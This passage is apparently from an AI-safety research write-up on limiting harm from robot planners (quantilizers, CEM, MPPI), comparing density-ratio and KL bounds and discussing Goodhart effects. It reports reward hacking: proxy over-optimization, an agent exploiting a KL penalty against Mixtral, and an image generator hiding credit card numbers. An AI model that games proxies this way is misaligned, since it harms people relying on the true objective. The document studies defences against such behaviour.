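| Man and colleagues, moving a cube | 99.8% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Yang and colleagues, average of five simulated tasks | 69.1% | 58.7% | 87.1% |

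The combination had the highest success rate in every row, but the real-robot result is less solid than it looks. With 80 trials per method, the combination succeeded 55 times against 44, and eight of the eleven extra successes came from one task.

These priors are meant to make the search more efficient. Liu and colleagues let the search move away from the policy's proposal whenever the world model predicts a better result elsewhere. On the real task where they varied the planning time, the planner reached its best success rate in about 10 seconds per decision with the prior, instead of 32. In their experiments, even a policy that by itself solved only 3.3% of medium-length block-pushing tasks raised the planner's success rate from about 34% to 48% at large search budgets. Such a policy can usefully guide a search, but its success rate gives no reason to treat it as a standard of safe behaviour.

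Earlier work in 2026 had similar aims. *PRISM* (2026) extracts an action prior from a world model's image features to make better use of limited samples. *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation* (2026) draws samples from a pretrained policy and starts MPPI from their mean and standard deviation. This replaces the policy's distribution with a Gaussian as the base distribution. If the policy is equally likely to pass a post on the left or the right, the Gaussian is centred on the post.

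The width of the Gaussian matters as much as its centre. On one two-armed manipulation task, Yang and colleagues got 18.9% success with a fixed spread and 78.7% with the much smaller spread taken from expert data, although the mean came from the same prior in both cases. For safety, this means that a trusted mean with hand-picked noise around it is not a trusted distribution. Their results don't really support their other conclusion, that the search does better without hard limits on how fast actions may change. Adding limits raised average success from 83.1% to 84.8% in the one version where they tried it, and they did not try it in their best version.

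Man and colleagues varied the share of candidates that came from the prior, a diffusion model. When all of them did, success at block-pushing fell to 61.3%, below the 79.4% of CEM with no prior. The test tasks moved the block about five times as far as the recordings did, so the recorded behaviour was too narrow for them. On the cube task, where the distances were similar to those in the recordings, every share above zero that they tried gave 100% success. A quantilizer would also be limited by a narrow base distribution, because it can only choose among actions that distribution already produces.

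### When ordinary behaviour is already harmful

Recordings of people or machines at work contain mistakes, and selecting recordings by proxy score can concentrate them. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) measures this on fifteen tasks where each recorded run has both a reward and a separate safety cost. Keeping the highest-reward runs increased the reward on all fifteen, but on twelve it also led to a higher safety cost than keeping the same number of runs at random. With random selection, the cost followed the share of unsafe runs in the data.

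The selection step is the same as a quantilizer's, so the cost bound would limit how much selection increases expected cost over the base, but this limit isn't useful if the base is bad enough. In the data for one task, a hopping robot, only 11% of the runs were safe. With a base that is unsafe 89% of the time, the upper bound on the probability of an unsafe run is 0.89/q, which is above 1 and therefore uninformative for any q below 0.89.

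One remedy is to clean the base distribution with a filter trained on safety labels before selecting from it. Cleaning lowers the base's expected hidden cost but does not change the factor 1/q. It works only if the filter is strict enough for the data. In *Certified Safety Curation*, a filter that kept 25% of the runs was safe on ten of the fifteen tasks. On the hopping robot task, fewer than 25% of the runs were safe, so the filter had to keep some unsafe ones, and the cost was 60, compared with 20 when the filter kept only 11%.

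### When the imitator is too certain, or not certain enough

A very accurate imitator creates a different problem. Suppose a network predicts with 97% confidence that a driver will steer −20° and spreads the remaining 3% over all other angles. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 then steers −20° at least 94% of the time, so it does little more than imitate. With q = 0.01, it can choose entirely from the other 3%. If that 3% reflects real variety among drivers, quantilization is working as intended, but if it reflects the network's own uncertainty, the quantilizer is selecting from the imitator's mistakes.

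Adding variety on purpose may help, for example by predicting what the driver would do from a slightly different position or speed, or by using many drivers. This assumes that small changes in the situation do not change which actions are safe, but they might near a post.

Continuous controls make it harder still to know how good the copy is. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) considers an expert who always does exactly the same thing in a given state. The expert's action is then a single point, to which a continuous density gives zero probability, and the standard guarantee for likelihood-based training becomes trivial. Rounding the actions to a finite set restores usable probabilities, because each action can then have a positive one. (This "quantization" has nothing to do with quantilizers.)

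The most serious difficulty arises in situations the demonstrations never covered. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could have produced the demonstrator's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. In a new situation, the imitator can't rule out actions that the demonstrator would never take, and an optimiser can seek those actions out.

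They argue that for any hypothesis about the demonstrator, there is a rival that predicts the same behaviour until some event E occurs and reward-seeking behaviour, aimed at the proxy reward, from then on. If E has never occurred, data cannot distinguish the two. The rival's program is Δ bits longer, so the rival keeps at least $2^{-Δ}$ of the original's weight. Δ is small when E and the reward are simple to describe. After E, the imitator therefore makes reward-seeking behaviour at least $2^{-Δ}$ times as likely as a true reward-seeker would.

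Cohen and colleagues state the result for KL divergence, but the same step bounds the density ratio by $2^{Δ}$. The problem therefore extends to quantilizers, which cap that ratio at 1/q. If q is below $2^{-Δ}$, the cap allows near-optimal pursuit of the proxy. How much this matters depends on Δ, which nobody knows for an actual neural network. At q = 0.1 the cap corresponds to 3.3 bits, and it's hard to see how a program for pursuing a reward after a particular event could be that short. At q = 10⁻⁹, or 30 bits, the concern is more plausible. More demonstrations help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They also fine-tuned an agent with a penalty for departing from Mixtral, an open language model, and found that the agent exploited the probability Mixtral leaves on simple behaviour. They describe the result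 as bad, though not catastrophic.

A quantilizer's bound is relative to the imitator, which may differ from the demonstrator. Suppose that the demonstrator never drives over the cable and the imitator does so once in 1,000 runs. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it once in ten. That is within the bound relative to the imitator, but no bound exists relative to the demonstrator. If the imitator never made any plan more than twice as likely as the demonstrator does, the two ratio bounds could be multiplied, and the quantilizer would make no plan more than 2/q times as likely as the demonstrator does. Ordinary imitation training does not ensure this, because it mainly penalises a network for giving too little probability to what the demonstrator did. Bounds on KL divergence cannot be combined in a similar way, even in principle. Cohen and colleagues give an example where two of the divergences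 are as small as one likes and the third is infinite.

Their proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. On a robot, asking for help could mean stopping or handing over control. They could not test the version with formal guarantees because it requires too much computation.

### Consensus sampling, when no single base is certain

Someone with several candidate bases, say clones trained by different teams, may believe that most of them are safe without knowing which. Averaging them is risky, since one bad clone out of three would supply a third of the plans. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a better way to combine n distributions when at least s of them are safe:

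1. Pick one of the n distributions at random and draw a plan from it.
2. Compute the plan's probability under all n distributions.
3. Accept the plan with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all n.
4. If the plan is rejected, try again. After R failed attempts, abstain.

Suppose two sound clones steer the cart past the post, one going left 60% of the time and the other 40%, while a third clone always hits the post. With s = 2, a plan that hits the post has probabilities 0, 0 and 1. The average of the two smallest is zero, so the procedure never accepts it. A plan to go left has probabilities 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and the procedure accepts it with probability 0.2/0.333, or 60%. Each attempt yields a plan 40% of the time, so the chance that the procedure abstains after five attempts is about 8%.

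The probability of a harmful output is guaranteed to be at most R times the average for the s safest distributions, whatever counts as harmful. In one attempt, the chance of drawing and accepting a given plan equals the average of the s smallest probabilities that the distributions give it. That can't exceed the plan's average probability over any s distributions, including the safest ones, and making up to R attempts multiplies the chance by at most R. This is also a ratio bound, so it combines with quantilization. If abstaining means a harmless stop, a quantilizer that uses the consensus output as its base has a probability of harm at most R/q times the average for the s safest distributions. With R = 5 and q = 0.1, the limit is 50 times that average.

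Kalai and colleagues tried the method on image generators, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. In 30 trials with R = 4, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number and never abstained. With so few trials, the true rate of either outcome could still be as high as 12%.

For robot plans, the main obstacle is overlap: unless the sound distributions often give similar probabilities to the same plans, the procedure will abstain most of the time. Two clones whose Gaussians have the same spread, but whose means differ by half a standard deviation in every control input, overlap by 72% for a single time step with two inputs and by 1.2% for a plan of 50 such steps. With three clones, two of them sound, the abstention bound of Kalai and colleagues then requires R to be about 370 to keep abstentions below 10%, and the ceiling on harm rises by the same factor. The method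 would suit short plans or a small menu of discrete manoeuvres much better.

The method also needs each plan's probability under every base, which makes diffusion priors difficult to use. The densities of latent codes are no substitute because each model has its own codes. The method doesn't help with an error that most of the clones share, either. If they were all trained on the same recordings, and nobody in those recordings encountered a cable, they may well all assign high probability to driving over one.

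## One round of elite selection: random elite, best elite or average

Suppose a CEM planner draws N plans from a trustworthy base distribution, scores them, keeps the k best as elites and stops after this one round. Whether the quantilizer's guarantee applies depends on whether the planner then outputs a random elite, the best elite or the average of all the elites.

### A random elite

On the eight-plan cart, choosing at random between the two elites is exactly the quantilizer with q = 1/4, because the eight plans are the whole base distribution. A real planner works from a sample of only N plans, but the quantilizer's ceiling still holds exactly for every N, even though a given sample may contain too many bad plans or miss the good ones.

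Let A be any set of plans, such as all those that take the cart over a power cable, and let P(A) be the probability that one draw from the base distribution lands in A. Among N draws, an average of N × P(A) land in A. The elites are some of those draws, so on average at most N × P(A) elites land in A. The planner picks each of the k elites with probability 1/k, and therefore

$$\Pr(\text{chosen plan in } A) \;=\; \frac{E[\text{number of elites in } A]}{k} \;\le\; \frac{N}{k}\,P(A)$$

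No plan is more than N/k times as likely as it is under the base distribution. With N = 500 samples and k = 50 elites, this limit is 10, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The limit also holds for the one command that a replanning robot executes, because it applies to any set of plans, including all plans that begin with a certain steering angle.

The proof doesn't use the scores, so the ceiling would still be 10 even if an adversary looked at the whole batch and chose the 50 elites. It does rely on conditions that an engineer can easily break by accident.

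Every candidate has to be a random draw from the base distribution. Walker and colleagues instead use precomputed points that cover the Gaussian evenly, which saves samples. But a planner that reused one fixed set of 500 points would choose among the same 500 plans at every call, and those plans have probability zero under a continuous base distribution.

The number of elites has to be fixed too. If a planner instead keeps every plan below some cost threshold, only one plan may qualify, and that plan then gets all the probability.

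The ceiling also rises when a planner discards plans that hit a known obstacle and redraws until the batch is full, as some do. On a cluttered course, Wang and colleagues had to reject 56% of the plans that their standard MPPI planner sampled. Rejecting that share makes each surviving plan 1/0.44, or about 2.3, times as likely as under the original base distribution, before any elite selection. A CEM planner that redrew this often would have a ceiling of about 23 instead of 10.

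### The best elite

A planner that sends the best elite keeps one plan out of N, so the same proof applies with k = 1 and gives a ceiling of N, or 500 in the example. Researchers have tested this method, called best-of-n selection, on language models and robot networks.

The difference shows up in rare accidents that score well. Suppose one plan in 10,000 takes the cart over the cable, and these plans have the lowest costs because the cable lies on a shortcut. A planner that copies the base distribution crosses the cable once in 10,000 decisions, and one that sends a random elite crosses it once in 1,000. A planner that sends the best elite crosses it about once in 20, because it does so whenever any of its 500 draws is such a plan.

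If a fraction p of the base distribution outscores a plan, the plan's density ratio under the best-elite rule is $N(1-p)^{N-1}$. Under the random-elite rule, the ratio is N/k times the probability that fewer than k of the other draws outscore the plan. The table gives the ratios for N = 500 and k = 50, assuming no two plans tie.

| Share of the base distribution that scores higher | Exact quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Random elite | Best elite |
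|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 303 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 8% | 10 | 9.4 | almost 0 |
| 10% | the cut-off | 4.8 | almost 0 |
| 12% | 0 | 0.7 | almost 0 |

The random elite has a blurred cut-off, since a plan near the boundary is among the best 50 in some batches and not in others. The optimality property still nearly holds, because on average 5.1% of the base distribution outscores a random elite, compared with 5.0% for the exact quantilizer.

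The best elite does much better on this measure, at 0.2%, and someone who trusts the score completely would choose it. However, its safety guarantee is weaker. The difference looks modest in KL divergence, which is about 5.2 for the best elite and at most 2.3 for a random one, but the best elite's ratio bound is 50 times as large.

If a faster processor allows 5,000 draws instead of 500, the ceiling for the best elite rises from 500 to 5,000, while the ceiling for a random elite from the top tenth stays at 10. A planner could hold the best-elite ceiling at 10 by drawing only ten plans, but then 9.1% of the base distribution would outscore its choice on average. Drawing many plans and picking a random elite is better for the same ceiling.

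### Averaging the plans

MPPI always averages its plans, and CEM often does. The base distribution produced each elite plan, but usually not the average of fifty elites.

Suppose the recorded drivers always steer around a patch of ice, half of them to the left and half to the right, and the cost function omits the ice. The base distribution's expected hidden cost from the ice is zero, so a random elite and the best elite both have zero hidden cost. If the elites split evenly between left and right, their average takes the cart straight across the ice. That plan lies outside the base distribution's support, so by Carey's theorem the harm is unbounded.

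A Gaussian base distribution has no such gaps, but averaging still removes the N/k ceiling. When batches are very large, the elites' mean hardly changes from one batch to the next. It is effectively one fixed plan, so its density ratio under a continuous base distribution is infinite.

In a smaller batch the mean varies a little, which makes the ratio finite but possibly enormous. Take the mildest case, where the score is useless and the 50 elites are simply 50 random draws from the Gaussian. Averaging them shrinks the spread of each control input by a factor of √50, so a steering angle at the centre becomes about 7 times as likely. For a plan of 50 time steps with two inputs each, the hundred factors multiply to about 10⁸⁵. (The best elite is also a single plan once the batch is fixed. But it is always one of the base distribution's own draws, which is why it has a ceiling of N.)

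Obstacles are the clearest case. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026), which concerns vehicles among moving obstacles, relies on the geometric fact that a path passing an obstacle on the left cannot change gradually into one passing on the right without crossing the obstacle. If two such paths share a start and an end, gradually shifting the weight from one to the other moves the averaged path from left to right, so for some weights it must hit the obstacle.

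The method behind that work lists all $2^n$ combinations of left and right for n obstacles, solves a separate planning problem for each and takes the lowest-cost solution. It avoids the averaging collision because it never averages across sides. But taking the lowest-cost solution is what a maximizer does, and it comes with no ratio bound.

Wang and colleagues tried a less drastic remedy in MPPI. They simulated a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, and compared the usual single Gaussian with a mixture of two, which can average left-hand and right-hand plans separately. With one update per command, the single Gaussian tended to keep the car heading for the obstacle, and the mixture reduced the share of rejected plans from 56% to 51%. With five updates per command, the share was about 46% for both, probably because the extra updates moved the single Gaussian to one side.

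Committing to one side early can make it hard to switch later. In a further test, an obstacle grew after the single Gaussian had settled on the right-hand route, and the planner struggled to change course. The mixture still had some weight on the left-hand route and switched to it.

### When averaging is harmless

Some hidden costs are convex, which means that the cost of an average is never more than the average of the costs. Wear on a steering motor is convex if it grows with the square of the steering angle. On the cart, the elites at −20° and +24° cause 400 and 576 units of wear, so a random elite causes 488 on average. Their mean, +2°, causes only 4. For any convex hidden cost h, the mean of the elites inherits the random elite's bound:

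$$E[h(\text{mean of elites})] \;\le\; E[h(\text{random elite})] \;\le\; \frac{N}{k}\,E_P[h]$$

In the same way, if harm is a convex function of the action sequence, MPPI's weighted average causes no more harm than a sequence drawn at random according to its weights would cause on average. This bound does not apply to collisions, because their harm is not convex, as the example of the cart and the post shows.

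If the hidden cost is smooth but not convex, the result depends on how close together the elites lie. Let L be a limit on how sharply h curves, and let V be the elites' mean squared distance from their own mean. Expanding h around the mean gives

$$h(\text{mean of elites}) \;\le\; \text{average of } h \text{ over the elites} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,L\,V$$

The first-order terms cancel because the elites' deviations from their mean add up to zero. For the cart's two elites, V is 22², or 484. If they lay 2° on either side of their mean, V would be 4 and the extra term would be 121 times smaller. Averaging is therefore reasonable when all the elites go round the obstacle on the same side and differ only slightly.

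An engineer can measure V. The galilai-group documentation for a software library for planning with world models, *Model-based planning solvers for action optimization*, describes a tool that records the spread of the elites in each round. L is harder to measure because nobody knows the hidden cost. At a sharp edge, such as a kerb or the border of the ice, no finite L exists.

### What existing planners send

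When used for control, CEM usually sends the first action of the mean. Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, introduced iCEM, a faster version that sends the first action of the best elite instead. They objected that the mean "was actually never evaluated", since the planner had scored the elites but not their average.

They also found a use for the mean. A sampled plan has some noise at every time step, and when a plan contains many numbers, a sample hardly ever lies near the centre of the Gaussian. Some tasks, such as reaching for an object, need cleaner movements. iCEM therefore adds the mean to its last batch as one more candidate and sends it only if it scores best. (When they added it in every round, performance fell, presumably because the Gaussian narrowed too quickly.)

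Scoring the mean first protects the cart only from hazards the cost function covers, so it helps with the post but not the ice. iCEM also carries over some elites from the previous time step, so some candidates in its first batch don't come from the base distribution.

iCEM sends the best elite, but at least one later planner, the one in *Sample-efficient Real-time Planning with Curiosity Cross-Entropy Method and Contrastive Learning* (2023), returns the mean.

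Software libraries differ just as much in what they return. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.modules.planners.cem*, the planner returns the mean of the elites, although it is described as returning the actions that "empirically maximised the returns". The galilai-group version of iCEM returns the mean by default, the opposite of the published method, and returns the best plan only if the user changes a setting. The planner in prt-rl's *cross_entropy* returns the best elite. Judging a planner therefore requires reading the line of code that returns the command, because the algorithm's name and description are not enough to establish what it returns.

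layeredrl, another library, offers the mean, the best plan or a setting called "random". This last option is easy to mistake for a random elite, but it draws a new plan from the refitted Gaussian. On the cart, about 35% of that Gaussian's draws lie within 10° of straight ahead, where there are no elites.

None of these planners sends a random elite. By default, prt-rl draws 100 plans and keeps 10, and galilai-group's iCEM draws 300 and keeps 30, so a random elite from the first round would have a ceiling of 10 in either library. The best elite would have a ceiling of 100 in prt-rl and 300 in iCEM. But prt-rl runs 5 rounds by default and iCEM runs 30, and none of these ceilings applies after a refit.

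A random choice also needs fresh randomness. galilai-group's planners use the random seed 1234 unless the user changes it. Two robots that started in the same state with that seed would draw the same plans, including any harmful ones.

### When the scores are noisy

Many simulators include randomness, such as wheel slip or disagreement among the networks in a learned model. A plan's score then depends partly on luck, and the planner may rank plans after running each one only once.

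Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) showed in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that, under these conditions, CEM optimises a quantile of the score rather than the average. If the planner keeps the top tenth, it favours the plan with the highest 90th-percentile score, however badly the runs below that percentile turn out.

Two years earlier, *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* (Goschin, Littman and Ackley, 2011) proved a result of this kind for evolutionary algorithms that keep a top fraction. The paper illustrates it with a dice game. A player rolls a die repeatedly, adds up the points and may stop at any time, but a 4 ends the game with a score of zero. A strategy is a target total at which to stop.

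Targets of 17 and 18 have the highest average score, a target of 11 has the highest median, and a target of 42 has the highest 90th-percentile score. A player who aims for 42 fails about 90% of the time and averages less than 5 points, while a player who aims for 17 averages more than 6. In simulations, repeatedly selecting the top half usually led to a target of 11. Selecting the top tenth led to 42, but only with a population of more than 1,000. A planner that keeps only a small fraction of its samples as elites can therefore converge on a manoeuvre that usually fails.

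Noise makes the planner's choices worse but does not change the N/k ceiling, because the proof does not depend on the scores. The 2011 analysis shows that, in a very large batch, one round multiplies a plan's probability by G/ρ, where G is the chance that the plan's noisy score beats the cut-off. Without noise, G is either 0 or 1, which gives the quantilizer. Noise allows values in between, but G is still at most 1, so the ratio never exceeds 1/ρ. If the score is pure noise, every plan has G = ρ and a random elite is a draw from the base distribution.

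Some remedies for noisy scores remove the ceiling on how much one round can raise a plan's probability. In 2013, Goschin and colleagues proposed Proportional CE, a variant that does optimise the average score. The 2011 paper analyses proportional selection, in which one round multiplies a plan's probability by its average score divided by the average over all plans. That factor has no fixed limit. For example, a plan that scores 100 times the average becomes 100 times as likely.

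Averaging several simulated runs of each plan before ranking keeps the ceiling, because the planner still selects k of the N plans, but it requires more simulation per plan. The CEM planner in omnisafe, a library for safe reinforcement learning, averages runs this way.

Wang and Lu (2026) argue in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* that when the number of simulations is fixed, repeated runs are a poor use of simulations because they leave fewer for further rounds. They propose giving each candidate a weight that reflects how likely it is to be elite, instead of all-or-nothing elite status. They use these weights to update the search distribution, but a planner could also use them as the probabilities for drawing its plan. If a candidate that is certain to be elite has weight 1/k, a doubtful one has less, so no weight exceeds 1/k and the ceiling is still N/k.

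## One round of exponential weighting: what the temperature limits

MPPI's temperature λ controls the planner's KL divergence from the base distribution. Lowering λ takes the planner further from that distribution, as lowering q does for a quantilizer. But λ is not equivalent to q, because a planner can keep a modest KL divergence while making a rare disaster many thousands of times more likely.

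MPPI normally averages the weighted plans, which can steer a cart into a post. To isolate the effect of the weights, we assume instead that the planner draws N plans from the base distribution and picks one at random, with the weights as probabilities.

### The distribution MPPI aims for

Let P be the base distribution. MPPI looks for the distribution Q that minimises

$$E_Q[S] + \lambda\, D(Q \,\|\, P)$$

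This is the expected cost plus a charge of λ for each unit of KL divergence from the base. The minimiser is

$$Q^*(x) = \frac{P(x)\,e^{-S(x)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = E_P\!\left[e^{-S/\lambda}\right]$$

To see why, take the logarithm of this formula, solve it for S(x) and substitute the result into the objective. For any Q,

$$E_Q[S] + \lambda\, D(Q\,\|\,P) \;=\; \lambda\, D(Q\,\|\,Q^*) \;-\; \lambda \ln Z$$

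Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative and is zero only when Q equals Q*. Williams and colleagues reach the same result differently, using a lower bound they call the free energy. They add that controls drawn from Q* have a lower expected cost than controls drawn from any other distribution. That is true only if the cost includes the KL penalty, since a planner that always chose the plan with the lowest S would have a lower expected S than Q*.

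The identity also gives MPPI's exponential weighting an optimality property like the quantilizer's. The quantilizer gets the best score for a given ratio bound, and Q* has the lowest expected cost of any distribution whose KL divergence from P is no larger than Q*'s.

### When a ceiling on the density ratio exists

The density ratio of a plan under Q* is $e^{-S(x)/\lambda}/Z$, which is highest for the lowest-cost plan. If no two costs differ by more than R, Z is at least $e^{-(S_{\min}+R)/\lambda}$, so no ratio exceeds $e^{R/\lambda}$. The costs on the eight-plan cart range from 1 to 9, so at λ = 1 this bound is e⁸, or about 2,980.

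The true maximum there is only 5.1. The range formula allows for the possibility that nearly every plan is as bad as the worst one. A better ceiling uses the base distribution's average cost. Because the exponential function is convex, Z is at least $e^{-E_P[S]/\lambda}$, and the ratio is therefore at most

$$e^{(E_P[S]-S_{\min})/\lambda}$$

This gives about 43 for the cart. It also implies that a ceiling exists whenever the cost has a lower bound and a finite average. Most robot cost functions meet these conditions because they sum nonnegative penalties.

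The ceiling may still be too high to be useful. Williams and colleagues set λ = 12.5 and used penalties of 10,000 for leaving the track or sliding too far sideways. If a tenth of the base plans incurred one full penalty, the average cost would be at least 1,000 and the ceiling could be as high as e⁸⁰. The actual maximum ratio might be far smaller, but the engineer would have to estimate it from the costs of sampled plans.

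Unlike a quantilizer's ceiling, this one depends on the proxy score, which may be wrong. Even a change of units alters it, because doubling every cost has the same effect as halving λ and squares the range ceiling.

If the costs are Gaussian under the base distribution, the density ratio has no upper bound, because it grows without limit as the cost falls and the cost can be arbitrarily low. In a finite batch of N samples, the ratio is still at most N, as it is for the best elite, because no weight exceeds 1.

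### What a limit on KL divergence allows

Suppose a disaster has probability ε under the base distribution and δ under the planner. Sorting plans into "disaster" and "no disaster" can't increase the KL divergence, so

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) \;\ge\; \delta \ln\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon} + (1-\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{1-\varepsilon} \;\ge\; \delta \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - \ln 2$$

The second step holds because δ ln δ + (1−δ) ln(1−δ) is never below −ln 2. Rearranging gives

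$$\delta \;\le\; \frac{D(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln 2}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of ln 10, about 2.3, and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to no more than one in 100,000. For another planner with the same KL divergence, the formula allows the probability of that disaster to be as high as 22%.

This is close to what can really happen. Suppose all plans cost the same, but an error in the model lowers the estimated cost of the disastrous plans by 12.4λ. Exponential weighting then chooses a disastrous plan about 20% of the time, with a KL divergence of ln 10. In the driving experiment, where λ was 12.5, this error would be about 155 units of cost. In general, an error that lowers a plan's estimated cost by 2.3λ multiplies its weight by ten relative to the other plans.

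KL divergence does limit the average hidden cost if very large hidden costs are rare enough. Put −h in place of S and 1/t in place of λ in the identity above, and it follows that for every positive t,

$$E_Q[h] \;\le\; \frac{D(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln E_P\!\left[e^{th}\right]}{t}$$

The right-hand side is finite only if the base distribution's average of $e^{th}$ is finite for some $t$, whereas the quantilizer's cost bound needs only a finite average of $h$.

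### The same KL divergence, two different tails

If the proxy scores are Gaussian under the base distribution, with standard deviation σ, exponential weighting at temperature λ shifts their distribution up by σ/λ standard deviations without changing its width. The KL divergence from the base distribution is half the square of that shift. Matching the 0.1-quantilizer's KL divergence of ln 10 therefore requires a shift of 2.15 standard deviations, or a temperature of 0.47σ.

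| | Base distribution | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Exponential weighting, λ = 0.47σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Average score, in standard deviations | 0 | 1.75 | 2.15 |
| Chance of a score above 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 74 | 1 in 5 |
| Chance of a score above 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 3,160 | 1 in 31 |
| Chance of a score above 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 350,000 | 1 in 460 |
| Highest density ratio | 1 | 10 | no limit |

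Exponential weighting has the better average score, as its optimality property requires. But it makes scores above 4 about 1,000 times likelier than the base distribution does, while the quantilizer makes them ten times likelier. If those scores are so high because the model is wrong, most of the hidden cost may lie there. (These figures are for very large batches. With 500 samples, no ratio can exceed 500.)

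Part of the gap comes from exponential weighting's higher average score, so it is fairer to compare the two at the same average. At λ = 0.57σ, exponential weighting gains 1.75 standard deviations, the same as the quantilizer, and has a smaller KL divergence (1.54), but it still makes scores above 4 about 390 times likelier. If we instead raise the quantilizer's average, q ≈ 0.04 gives a gain of 2.15 standard deviations and makes no outcome more than about 25 times likelier.

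Exponential weighting also gives some probability to mediocre plans. In the table's example, 19% of its draws come from plans that the 0.1-quantilizer would reject. These draws keep the KL divergence down, but they do nothing to offset the hidden cost of the extreme plans.

### When score errors have heavy tails

Gaussian errors are fairly mild. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The paper is about language models trained on human feedback with a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, but its main theorem applies to probability distributions in general. If a quantity has a heavy upper tail under the base distribution, another distribution can make its average arbitrarily large while keeping the KL divergence from the base arbitrarily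 close to zero.

The proof works by raising the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. The average rises by about c or more, because the outcomes that exceed the threshold are each worth more than t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, this bound shrinks to zero as t grows.

For example, suppose the score overstates a plan's value by more than t with probability 1/t², for t of 1 or more. The average overstatement under the base distribution is 2, and one plan in a million is overstated by more than 1,000. Raising the total probability of those plans to 1% increases the average overstatement to 22, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. Raising the total probability of plans overstated by more than a million to 0.001% gives the same average with a KL divergence of only 0.00015.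 These changes require density ratios of 10,000 and 10 million, so a ratio bound of 10 rules out both. Under that bound, the average overstatement is at most about 6.3.

If the score inherits such a tail, Z is infinite and MPPI's target distribution doesn't exist. The planner will still produce an output from a finite batch, but the plan with the largest error will often get nearly all the weight. When that happens, the planner behaves like one that sends the best elite.

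A robot whose cost is a sum of penalties is safe from this failure because its score can't exceed zero. The danger is greater for values predicted by a neural network or for open-ended rewards, such as distance travelled in a simulator whose collision errors add energy. Damage can also have a heavy tail when the score does not, and the harm then depends on how tightly the bounded score limits the ratio.

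#### How far the result applies

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the failure isn't specific to KL divergence. They consider an agent that chooses at random among options scoring above a threshold, where the score is the true value plus an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of the agent's choices falls back to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises. The same happens with a quantilizer as q approaches zero. Its ratio bound limits the harm at any fixed q but doesn't ensure that a smaller q will improve the true result.

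A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post behind the paper, objected to the word "catastrophic" because ending up where you started isn't very bad. The post's authors replied that nothing worse could happen under independence, and that they wanted to show failure even in that case. Another commenter thought independence was implausible, because a proxy that works in ordinary situations may break down completely in unusual ones.

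Later work supports the second objection. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, give an example where large errors occur mostly when the true value is small. As the threshold on the score rises, the average true value among samples above it falls to its minimum, well below the base distribution's average. But when the true value and the error are jointly Gaussian, even if correlated, and the true value varies more than the error, selecting on the score keeps raising the true value.

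Light tails don't guarantee success either. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the true value is Gaussian, and the score is exactly right for unusually good or bad options but has zero-mean Gaussian noise for middling ones. The highest scores come almost entirely from lucky middling options, so strong selection doesn't improve the true value. A simulator that is accurate for cautious and for reckless driving, but not in between, could have this flaw.

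Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scores have heavy tails by sampling scores from two reward models for language, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 generated by a language model. They mostly found light tails. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35. This is reassuring for those models, but the search could not cover all possible sequences, and the results don't carry over to robot cost functions.

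### Measures between KL divergence and the ratio bound

The main constructive reply is *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which replaces KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P) = E_Q\!\left[\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right] - 1$$

Chi-squared divergence averages the density ratio itself, while KL divergence averages its logarithm, so large ratios count for much more in chi-squared divergence. A quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 1/q − 1, which is 9 for q = 0.1. In the matched Gaussian example, exponential weighting has the same KL divergence as the quantilizer but a chi-squared divergence of 99.

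The paper assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base distribution, and it proves a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a similar bound that is easy to derive for a single choice of plan. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their base averages. The true reward then equals r times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If the planner raises the average proxy by g, the remainder can fall by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$ on average, so

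$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

At a correlation of r = 0.9, the 0.1-quantilizer is certain to improve the true reward by at least 0.5 standard deviations, while exponential weighting with the same KL divergence could lower it by 2.3 standard deviations. Guaranteeing any improvement requires a correlation above 0.81 for the quantilizer and above 0.98 for exponential weighting.

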